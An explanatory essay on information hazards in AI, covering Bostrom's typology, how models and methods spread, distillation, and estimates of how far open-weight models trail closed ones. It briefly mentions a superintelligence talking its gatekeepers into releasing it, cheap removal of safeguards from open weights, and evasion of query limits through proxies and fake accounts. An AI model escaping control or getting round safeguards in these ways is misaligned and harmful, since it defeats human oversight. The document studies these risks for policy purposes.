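# Information hazards in AI: how true technical information can give malicious actors new capabilities

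## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and writers on biological security and artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it. Bostrom's standard examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Both are dangerous because they are accurate. A blueprint full of mistakes would be much less useful.

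AI companies and academic researchers publish much of what they learn, including methods, code and sometimes whole working models, and they cannot choose who reads it. One worrying reader is an authoritarian government that wants to send every citizen individually tailored propaganda. Suppose its engineers cannot build a system to do this, and published research supplies the know-how they lack, meaning the ideas, methods, settings, code, data and practical skill that go into building or using a capability. The government then gains a new capability, even though nobody has lied or stolen anything.

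### Bostrom's definition

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A 2009 draft of the paper has the same definition, so the concept predates today's chatbots by more than a decade. People who use the term often leave out one part of the definition.

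Bostrom puts the word "true" in brackets, but it limits the subject to accurate information. False information can also harm people, for instance by persuading them that a cancer-causing drug is safe. Bostrom leaves out such cases because many of the ways they do damage are obvious, whereas the harm from accurate information is easier to miss. He also assumes an everyday notion of truth and sets aside philosophical disputes about it.

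The definition covers "dissemination or the potential dissemination" of information, so a file that has never left a laboratory's computers can already be an information hazard if thieves might copy it. A discovery can therefore create a risk before anyone decides whether to publish it. Bostrom gives the example of a country that develops a better weapon through military research. Its enemy learns of the weapon through spies or by watching it in use, and the country later faces the same weapon in war.

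An information hazard is a risk, so it may never cause harm. In a post explaining the concept, Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology. Writing the paper can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. When there is no specific reason to expect harm, only a feeling that there might be some, Convergence Analysis recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" instead.

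The last part of the definition, "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", covers two kinds of hazard. Some information hurts people directly, as in Bostrom's example of a dying mother who will die in peace if the letter reporting her son's death in a distant war arrives late. Other information, such as a weapon blueprint, is harmless to read but enables someone with a motive, materials and some skill to cause harm. The hazards of AI know-how are nearly always of this second kind.

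Bostrom excludes two further kinds of harm. The first is harm that comes from the act of commanding, as when a dictator shouts "Invade that country!", even though the command spreads information in a sense. The second is harm that is right to inflict. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding and arrest him, that can be a good outcome, though Bostrom concedes that the information is still a hazard from the criminal's point of view. An authoritarian government could likewise call a list of its own secret prisons an information hazard, and from its point of view the label would fit. Anyone who uses the term in an argument about publishing ought to say who is at risk.

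An information hazard may still be worth publishing. Bostrom did not try to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and wrote that "in many cases, the best response is no response". *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) makes a similar point about research into whether AI systems could have experiences of their own. It says some of this work would be worth doing even though it would produce hazardous information, partly because researchers could protect the sensitive results. It also says some biological weapons research is not worth doing.

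### The ingredients of an AI model

A language model is a program that produces text. Most of what it can do depends on its weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Training is the process that sets them. The model makes predictions about example data, and a procedure measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

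Training an AI model requires data, such as text, images or records of human judgements, and computing power, which for the largest models means thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. It also requires algorithmic insight, which is knowledge of how to arrange the model and its training to get a better result from the same chips and data. Developers usually begin with a long initial training on general material and then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, in which they include letting a model use more computing power while it composes an answer.

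Model weights, data and algorithmic insight are information, so a person can pass them on in a file, a paper or a conversation, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, buy or smuggle.

### Six ways for information to carry a risk

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by what one person passes to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon blueprint. In AI, these details might be a model's weights or the exact settings that made a difficult training run succeed.

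An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or from the news that something can be done, without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. That may be enough guidance for what Bostrom calls a "suitably prepared developer", who can work out the rest, but it is of little use to somebody with no laboratory and no physicists. An editor who cuts the technical appendix to make a paper safer therefore removes a data hazard but leaves the idea hazard.

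An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, without knowing which deserve effort. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, they reveal to every listener that viruses look more promising than conventional explosives. Such discussion is more useful to an attacker when the defenders are better at finding their own worst weakness.

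Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So the fact that an idea is already public doesn't fully justify publishing it again, but trying to stop people from discussing it isn't a reliable way to reduce the risk. Bostrom doesn't say how to measure the risk added by the extra attention. If an idea is already in every newspaper, one more article presumably adds very little.

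The three remaining modes matter less for AI know-how. A template hazard arises when people imitate an example, as when a rival firm copies the way a successful laboratory organises its work. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person who does it. For example, a serious academic may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like one. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented, since a vivid description can provoke states of mind that a dry one would not.

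### Enemies, competitors and progress in general

Bostrom's second classification sorts hazards by effect, and the table has more than two dozen entries. Four of them bear on AI know-how.

Enemy hazard is the risk that an existing or potential enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. Bostrom's military examples show that a new weapon can hurt its inventor most. The United States might do well not to pioneer weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because it depends unusually heavily on electronics. Also, if a leading country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster does not widen its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

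A competitiveness hazard arises when a rival learns something that worsens another party's position, even if the rival means no harm. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses the job to someone who knew more.

An information infrastructure misuse hazard arises when a system serves a harmful purpose by working exactly as its designers intended. Bostrom's example is a state database that helps the government monitor its people. A trustworthy government may build the database, but a later government may inherit it and misuse it.

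A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities open to accident or abuse by anyone. Bostrom's example is physics before the Second World War, when people who had entered the profession for the joy of discovery laid the groundwork for the atomic bomb. Bostrom distinguishes this from an enemy hazard, where the concern is that a particular rival gains relative to us. A development hazard involves technology that a wide range of people, groups and states could abuse, regardless of who is in conflict at the time. Bostrom admits that the boundary is vague and that one technology can pose both hazards.

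The table's entry for "artificial intelligence hazard" regularly confuses readers who come to it from AI. Bostrom uses the term for danger from the cognitive powers of the program itself, such as a superintelligent system that talks its human gatekeepers into letting it out. The term does not cover people who misuse AI know-how. Bostrom says AI risks can also enter the typology in the same way as the risks of any other dangerous technology, and misuse cases belong there, as enemy hazards or development hazards.

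### Classifying the propaganda case

The example of the authoritarian government with its personalised propaganda can involve an enemy hazard, a development hazard, or both. Published know-how that strengthens this government against the people it threatens, such as dissidents, exiles or perhaps a neighbouring country, is an enemy hazard for those people. It may not be one for the researchers who wrote the paper, who may live far away and face no threat from the government. If the same methods would work just as well for fraudsters, unscrupulous election campaigns and many other governments, the know-how is also a development hazard.

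Part of the operation may be better described as an infrastructure misuse hazard. To tailor a message, the government has to know something about its reader, and it could get this information from an existing database of private messages or search queries. Withholding a research paper would not prevent this misuse.

The hazard comes from true technical information about how to produce and target propaganda. The propaganda itself need not be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because a message may be false, or it may be an appeal or a threat that is neither true nor false.

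Bostrom discussed a fairly similar case in 2011. He noted that companies such as Google hold personal data on hundreds of millions of users, and that a "twenty-first century Stalin" would find it useful to have the security service search citizens' emails and search queries. The most valuable material might be what people wrote before the dictator came to power, when they had no reason to be careful. In a footnote, he added that a good government could use the same data well. He also worried that a surveillance system in one country might set a precedent that inspires a worse government elsewhere, which is an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

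Later in the paper, Bostrom lists technologies for monitoring and modifying human behaviour, including face and voice recognition, lie detection, drugs and neural implants, and adds that social science might learn to predict what triggers unrest. In the worst case, he writes, such capabilities could help bring about "new and permanent forms of totalitarianisms", possibly across the whole world. He does not estimate how likely this is, nor does he mention machine-written persuasion in this discussion. We can use the typology to identify what kind of risk the propaganda case would be, but not to establish whether the government really lacked the know-how or whether the propaganda would work.

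### Similar concepts

Of the concepts related to information hazards, misinformation is the easiest to distinguish. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of what can go wrong when models generate text, adopts Bostrom's definition for true outputs and covers false or misleading ones in a separate chapter. Propaganda can involve both, because a campaign can use sound engineering to spread lies. The lies are misinformation, the engineering is a possible information hazard, and the two call for different remedies.

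Dual-use research is research whose results people can use for good or harm. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explains "dual-use" the same way. Dual use and information hazards overlap heavily, but neither concept contains the other. A laboratory machine can be dual-use without being information, and the address where a witness is hiding from a gang may be an information hazard even though it didn't come from research.

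Trade secrets differ mainly in who gets hurt when they leak. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a special case of competitiveness hazard, where one firm obtains what another firm owns and the owner suffers. For example, the public loses nothing if a secret soft drink recipe leaks. A training method can be both a trade secret and an enemy hazard, so a company that declines to publish one may be protecting its revenue, other people's safety or both, and an outsider will often find it hard to tell which.

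The last related concept has caused the most confusion because it goes by the same name. In some online communities, "infohazard" means an idea that harms the person who learns it. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* argues for keeping the word to that sense, and its everyday example is a spoiler for a novel, which a reader might prefer not to hear. It proposes a new word, "exfohazard", for information like the DNA sequence of smallpox, which doesn't damage the thinking of anyone who sees it but which society would prefer nobody had. A commenter replied that people in biodefence still use the older, broader meaning and may as well keep it.

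The complaint has some merit, because the two kinds of information call for opposite precautions: protecting the person who learns the information, or protecting everyone else from that person. But as Convergence Analysis points out, Bostrom's definition always included both, and harm to the knower is only a subset. The broader meaning is the useful one for AI know-how, since an engineer who learns how to train a persuasive model isn't harmed by learning it.

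### Hard cases

A file of model weights counts as information under a widely used definition, even though it contains billions of numbers that nobody can read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes this definition, on which information is data that are well-formed and meaningful. A simple array of numbers can qualify, and no reader has to understand it. On this view, Egyptian hieroglyphs were information before anyone found the Rosetta Stone. A weights file qualifies because it has a fixed format and a definite function for the software that loads it. It is less clear how the file could be true, since it makes no statement.

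It is harder to say whether model weights can be "true". *Information and Truth* distinguishes factual information, which can be phrased as "the information that x", from instructional information. Weights resemble instructions, which are sound or unsound rather than true or false. The same applies to Bostrom's own example of a weapon blueprint, so "true" should be read broadly enough to include "accurate" or "it works". On that reading, a working weights file is clearly a data hazard if the model could help someone do harm, but a corrupted copy that produces gibberish is not.

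A benchmark score, which is a model's result on a standard test, is clearly a factual statement but contains almost no detail. It may be an idea hazard if it shows for the first time that a machine can do a dangerous task. Most scores don't show this, and calling them even "potential information hazards" would be an exaggeration. A score that a company made up falls outside the definition, though it might still prompt a rival's engineers to rush to achieve the same result.

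If a group follows bogus weapon instructions and accidentally poisons a bystander, the instructions caused harm but are not an information hazard, because they were false. An accurate report of false content can still be hazardous, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and will do whatever it commands, but he doesn't know that it commands its readers to drink sea water. Telling Bob what the scripture contains is telling the truth, and it harms him. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard, where true information misleads someone because of the false beliefs they already hold. By the same reasoning, the statement "this manual recommends these steps" can be a hazardous truth even when the steps are nonsense. That seems right for Bob, but it has little bearing on know-how, because a false recipe gives its reader no new ability unless parts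 of it happen to be correct, in which case the correct parts are the concern.

A chatbot's true answer can fit this definition. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* points out that a model might repeat a secret from its training data or infer one that no single document states. In one of its examples, a user asks which members of parliament are most likely to accept a bribe, and the model works out the correct answer from voting records and other material. The paper adds that correctly inferring something sensitive is not always hazardous, since openness can also protect people.

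OpenAI has a rule headed "Don't provide information hazards", and there the term has a narrower and stricter meaning than Bostrom's. The rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people, and permits neutral facts. The model may confirm that the Ebola virus is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens. It must not explain how to multiply a dangerous sample. Here the label does work as a verdict, because OpenAI has already decided what to withhold and uses the term for the result. Targeted political manipulation comes under a separate rule, which makes sense, as the worry there is about persuasive text rather than facts. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a revision of the document in August 2026, and the main changes it lists concern other subjects.)

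*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, objected that the rule did not distinguish information that enables a catastrophe from information that enables self-harm. It argued that the first kind needs much stronger protection against people who try to get around it. The rule repeated an old confusion between danger to others and danger to the listener.

### Whether the concept covers too much

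Bostrom's definition covers information about hydrogen bombs, football results and bad news from the front. Bostrom also counts medical advances that reduce infant mortality as a development hazard, because of the harm overpopulation might do, and concludes that information hazards are "ubiquitous". A reader of the Convergence Analysis post objected that if all basic research might be an information hazard, the concept becomes "rather vacuous". Researchers cannot use the concept to decide what to publish if it applies to everything.

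Bostrom's stated aim was more modest. He wanted to draw attention to risks that people easily overlook and to "create a vocabulary" for discussing them. By that standard the concept does fairly well. Someone who knows the difference between data and idea hazards will not assume that a paper is safe once its code has been removed, and anyone who has heard of attention hazards will at least hesitate before compiling the ten most effective ways to manipulate voters from public articles. Convergence Analysis also narrows the concept by asking for a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to all of biology. The reader who raised the objection suggested estimating how many steps separate a piece of research from a concrete danger.

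The concept does offer as little guidance for decisions as the objection claims, though. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) makes a related criticism. It argues that infohazard thinking in AI safety relies on a "great man" picture of science, when progress in nearly all fields comes from many people. If that is right, one group's secrecy may matter less than its members think, and they can't tell from the definition alone whether it does.

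*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee that wants to withhold a result must write down who could misuse it, how and on what scale, how plausible and how large the harm is, and whether removing some details or limiting access would be enough. The committee must also record the level of disclosure it has chosen and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Before withholding a paper on personalised persuasion, for example, the committee would have to name the sort of government that might use the method and describe what it could then do to how many people.

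## What can be passed on in AI development, and how it spreads

A laboratory that finishes an AI project can share anything from a one-sentence announcement of the result to a finished program that anyone can use on a website. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, arranged the options on a scale of availability, from a mere idea through a detailed paper to trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Hagendorff observes that the fewer details researchers share, the more expertise a stranger needs to repeat their work. "Forbidden knowledge" is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People consider some knowledge forbidden because of how researchers obtained it, for instance through unethical experiments on people. Hagendorff considers only knowledge that would do harm once it was public, which is close to Bostrom's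 information hazard.

### From a bare result to a finished tool

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning, software that imitates a particular person's speech, as its running example. The software is useful for translation and audio editing, but a scammer can also use it to impersonate someone's son on the phone.

If the builders of such a system announce only the result, perhaps with a few samples, the announcement is at most an idea hazard, useful mainly to a group that was already close to building one. Anyone who wants to build their own still has to find a method, collect recordings, write the software and pay for the training.

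A description of the method covers the network's general design and the stages of its training. Readers who have it don't have to search for an approach that works, but they still need data, chips, and engineers who can turn the description into a program.

Exact settings include the size of the network, the proportions of different kinds of training data, and how much the training procedure adjusts the weights at each step. An engineer can find good settings for a small model by trial and error, but a bad guess on a very large one can waste weeks of work by thousands of chips. Knowing these settings therefore greatly helps an organisation that already has the chips and the engineers, but is practically useless to an amateur.

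Someone who receives code does not have to write it. A competent programmer can run training code that they could never have invented, though they may need to adapt it to different machines, and it is useless without data and computing power. Hagendorff points out that code may come with or without explanatory comments, and with or without the settings.

A good dataset can be the slowest thing to make, particularly if people have to record or judge every item. Anyone who receives the dataset can use it to train a new model or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than training from scratch.

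A recipient of model weights can skip the original training and needs only suitable computers and somebody who can set them up. Those requirements can still be an obstacle. The weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, take up about 350 gigabytes, and the best AI chip on the market in 2022 held 80, so a user needed at least five chips to load the model. The recipient can also change the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

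To use a ready-made tool, a person needs only access to it and a purpose. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a freely available network-probing program that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

This order is not strict. Hagendorff's scale puts source code above trained models, but the order should be reversed for today's largest models, because the weights contain the product of the expensive training run and the code does not. The ranking also depends on who wants the items, since a national laboratory may care most about the settings, while only a tool is useful to a fraudster.

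Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the same material by the kind of adversary it helps. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm without modifying it, and it helps those with very little skill or too little motivation to bother otherwise. A data hazard, in their version, is detailed information or outputs such as models, training data and code. It helps adversaries who have some technical ability but no access to first-rate researchers. An attention hazard helps adversaries who had not realised that the technology could serve them. Precautions against misuse can conflict. A public warning about voice cloning may give criminals the idea of using it, but without public concern telephone companies may not bother to make caller numbers harder to fake.

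Turning research into a product takes work, and sometimes nobody does it. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. Synthetic faces did become easy to produce when websites began generating them instantly for anyone, over a year after researchers could make fairly good ones. Makers of fake accounts then no longer needed photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this increase in access a ratchet because it generally can't be reversed.

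Hagendorff expected such "deskilling" to continue. While OpenAI and others held back their full-size text generators in 2019, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence offered Grover, a website where anyone could produce a fake news article on any topic.

AI has since made some less detailed kinds of information more useful too. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working out an attack from a fix normally takes a skilled specialist. Hagendorff's rule about details and expertise still holds, but a downloaded model can now supply some of the expertise.

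### What safety tests can give away

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or manipulating people, and the tests also produce know-how. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend more of this testing but warn about what testers share afterwards.

Evaluation results may show that a new offensive technology works, and so encourage investment in weapons programmes or "methods for digital oppression of citizens". When competing developers share results, Shevlane and colleagues suggest reporting only that a model has passed some high threshold, not its detailed scores. Developers who learn that they are behind might cut corners on safety to catch up.

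Test datasets are a less obvious problem. Another developer can fine-tune a model on a test's difficult questions and correct answers, teaching it the ability the test was meant to detect. Google DeepMind had a test called "Make-me-say", in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Transcripts of conversations in which the model succeeded would help someone train a manipulative chatbot.

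Testers also develop elicitation techniques, such as cleverly worded instructions or extra fine-tuning, to get a model to show everything it can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that, with no change to its weights, it performed significantly better when it wrote out its intermediate steps. A developer who judges a model by what it can do at release may therefore underestimate what other people will later get it to do, and cannot recall the weights once they are public.

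Researchers sometimes train a dangerous model on purpose to study it. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between following an off-the-shelf recipe, which adds little, and doing work original enough for an academic conference. They compare the original work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and say it may need very high security.

### Routes from one group to another

Publication is the simplest route of diffusion: one group puts a paper, a program or a set of weights online, and another downloads it. In replication, a group tries to rebuild a particular system from whatever its makers have disclosed. In incremental research, a laboratory makes modest changes to known methods to improve its own models and ends up with something as good as a rival's, without trying to rebuild the rival's system.

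Incremental research is particularly hard to restrict. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip problem", where progress comes in steps so small that nobody can say which one was dangerous, and a "composition problem", where two harmless pieces of research become harmful when combined. A reviewer who looks at one paper at a time is likely to miss both problems.

A thief can take everything at once. Shevlane and colleagues tell developers to plan for theft by insiders, such as staff and contractors, and by outsiders, including foreign states. Weights can also leak after a limited release. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

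Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and which warning signs in a training run are harmless. Restricting access to files doesn't prevent this, because staff remember what they learned. The spread of this knowledge is hard to measure because the recipient may never write it down.

In independent discovery, two groups reach the same result without any contact, often because they have read the same earlier work. Although this is not strictly a form of spread, it matters when deciding whether to publish, because a laboratory that keeps a method secret gains only the time until somebody else finds it.

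The remaining route, distillation, requires neither a published paper nor a stolen file. It has caused much of the recent argument about China, and it is easier to understand after looking at an older case that mostly involved other routes.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private and sold hosted access. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) studied nine models, including GPT-3, to see how other organisations obtained similar ones. To count as GPT-3-like, a model had to be of the same general type and to have used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, compared with about 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The threshold is only a rough measure of ability, since developers can waste computing power. The nine also include two attempts that fell short: PanGu-α, from Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from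 the independent research collective EleutherAI.

A Rethink Priorities study dates the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind did not describe Gopher publicly for another year. Other organisations produced comparable models from May 2021 onwards. A deliberate replication took 23 months. Meta completed it in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which was also the first openly released model as good as GPT-3.

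Until OPT-175B was released, laboratories had mostly reached GPT-3's level through incremental research and had released none of the resulting weights. OPT-175B made replication followed by open publication the main route. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) ranks access to computing power as the greatest obstacle and expertise second. Free software tools and publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the spread. A companion piece, *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022), finds that the cost of replication fell a great deal in two years, partly because chips gave more computing per dollar and partly because of published information and open-source software. Even so, only well-funded companies, or partnerships that included them, had replicated GPT-3.

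Published training details probably helped these organisations more than any released code did. OpenAI never released GPT-3's training code, but its paper gave the dimensions of the network, the mixture of data and the main settings. A rich laboratory can write its own code, and free tools such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM could already split a large model across many chips. But the laboratory cannot easily work out which settings will succeed at a size it has never tried, because the only sure way to find out is to pay for a training run. EleutherAI had good code and had built a large public dataset, but its model reached only 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, largely because it lacked chips.

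Many of the study's estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, and none of its cases involved theft or a leak. GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy, since much smaller organisations soon had image generators comparable to OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The study's ranking of obstacles probably holds for very large models but may not hold for smaller, specialised ones, which might be good enough for a propagandist.

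### What Chinese laboratories have published

DeepSeek published a paper on its V3 model in December 2024 and another on its R1 model in January 2025, and released the weights of both models. R1 attracted attention because it showed that a particular kind of training could make a model reason step by step. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, this led investors and journalists back to the V3 paper, which had already been public for weeks, and they concluded that training a leading model might cost much less than they had thought.

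Other companies built on the design. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a detailed technical report. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes it as a "DeepSeek-like" model with about a trillion weights. Moonshot built incrementally on a rival's publication, then published improvements of its own. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot described a new way of connecting a network's layers before using it in Kimi K3, and that this method matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute. The saving is like having a quarter more chips (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), but it helps only those who can already train large models.

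These laboratories don't publish everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the data and code needed to replicate or study the model. Most of the famous Chinese releases are open-weight. A government that downloads one can use and adapt the model and learn the method from the accompanying paper, but it would have to assemble its own data to build the next model.

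### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. This can be done through hosted access, even if the strong model's owner has never published anything about how it works. The developer also needs a reasonably good model to start from and computing power for the training. The copy acquires habits and skills that show up in the answers, but the developer does not learn how the original was designed or trained.

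A model's owner can limit each customer's queries and close suspicious accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers evaded these controls with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, harvested the outputs of leading American models and replicated their capabilities. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data.

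The Republican chairmen who led the inquiry want Congress to act against Chinese models, and they drew partly on classified briefings that outsiders can't check. Their other sources included hearings and agency advisories, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The claim that large-scale harvesting took place seems well supported, but it is harder to establish that harvesting explains much of China's progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* presents Moonshot's model as the work of a laboratory that is good at scaling up known ingredients, including data, algorithms and tools. Both accounts may be partly true, since a competent laboratory can get more out of stolen answers than an incompetent one.

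One of the House committee's examples fits the stronger claim poorly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A foreign company would have struggled to collect millions of answers from a model that was not on general sale. But Zhipu could have used answers from other models, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold access to. It came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was also a large advance in hacking ability.

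Distillation followed by open release weakens the protection that hosted access gives. Even if a company keeps its weights secret and monitors its customers, some of its model's abilities can end up in a file that anyone can download and use without monitoring. The recipients need not be hostile. The House committee's investigation found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

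### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Several groups have estimated how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Their estimates range from about three to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released. Delays have become much shorter since OPT-175B, which took 23 months to match GPT-3.

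Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, a similar count in the summer of 2021 would have missed Gopher, which had been better than GPT-3 for months. The lag also describes only past progress, so it doesn't indicate when an open model will reach 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the field that day.

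Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the scores. It used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the leading model's, the average lag rises to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

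Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Across the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, open models trailed by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Anyone who relies on public scores may therefore overestimate how far know-how has spread.

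The choice of tests can even change when the gap appears to have been smallest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the time of DeepSeek R1. But by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind six months earlier. Small differences between these estimates should not carry much weight.

A general average can also hide differences between skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis in July 2026 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models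 to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The House committee argues that nobody can safely assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity any more, which fits AISI's range better than Epoch's. Neither estimate covers persuasion, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla found that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of tasks they can complete. That length doubles roughly every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4 ÷ 5.5). But Mozilla adds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks of under eight hours.

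For misuse, that last point may matter more than the size of the gap. Somebody who wants fluent, varied messages in several languages doesn't need the best model, and if an older open-weight model can write them, the lag for that purpose is zero. These estimates also leave out running costs, which matter because the largest open models need a lot of expensive chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

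The supply of open weights also depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has treated open models as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, but has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will train their models directly on feedback from their users, which may give them an advantage that published papers can't pass on. In 2022 Cottier expected groups that objected to secrecy to keep releasing their own versions of leading models for at least five years, and four years later the releases continue. Cottier thought a substantial decline after those five years was more likely than not, either because the leaders would have pulled too far ahead or because the groups would have come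 to think releasing models was too dangerous.

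## When a publication gives an attacker something new

A paper on personalised persuasion strengthens an authoritarian government only if the government's engineers can use it and would otherwise have lacked the knowledge in it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made these two conditions the attacker's side of a framework for judging whether publishing research increases misuse. The defender's side covers how the same paper helps people trying to prevent harm. Absorption capacity is an actor's ability to understand and apply the knowledge it receives. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the same knowledge without the publication.

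### Getting the knowledge anyway

An attacker can work out unpublished knowledge alone, hear it from another attacker, or wait for other researchers to publish it.

Whether attackers could discover something without the publication depends on who has the expertise and equipment. In some fields, only people who would never misuse the knowledge could find it, while in others the potential attackers include world-leading experts. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, one fear was that states would use such models for disinformation. Shevlane and Dafoe thought it quite possible that those states employed researchers who could do the work unaided. It also matters what the publication contains. A range of groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's original idea.

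Sharing between attackers makes independent discovery more important. Suppose ten hostile groups each have a 5 percent chance of discovering a method this year. If they share all their discoveries, each group's chance of having the method by the end of the year rises from 5 percent to about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), because one group's discovery gives all ten the method. Allied governments might well share propaganda methods, though rivals probably wouldn't.

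Publication by other researchers is the most disputed route. Shevlane and Dafoe list it, but argue that researchers should ignore it when deciding whether to publish.

### Being able to use it

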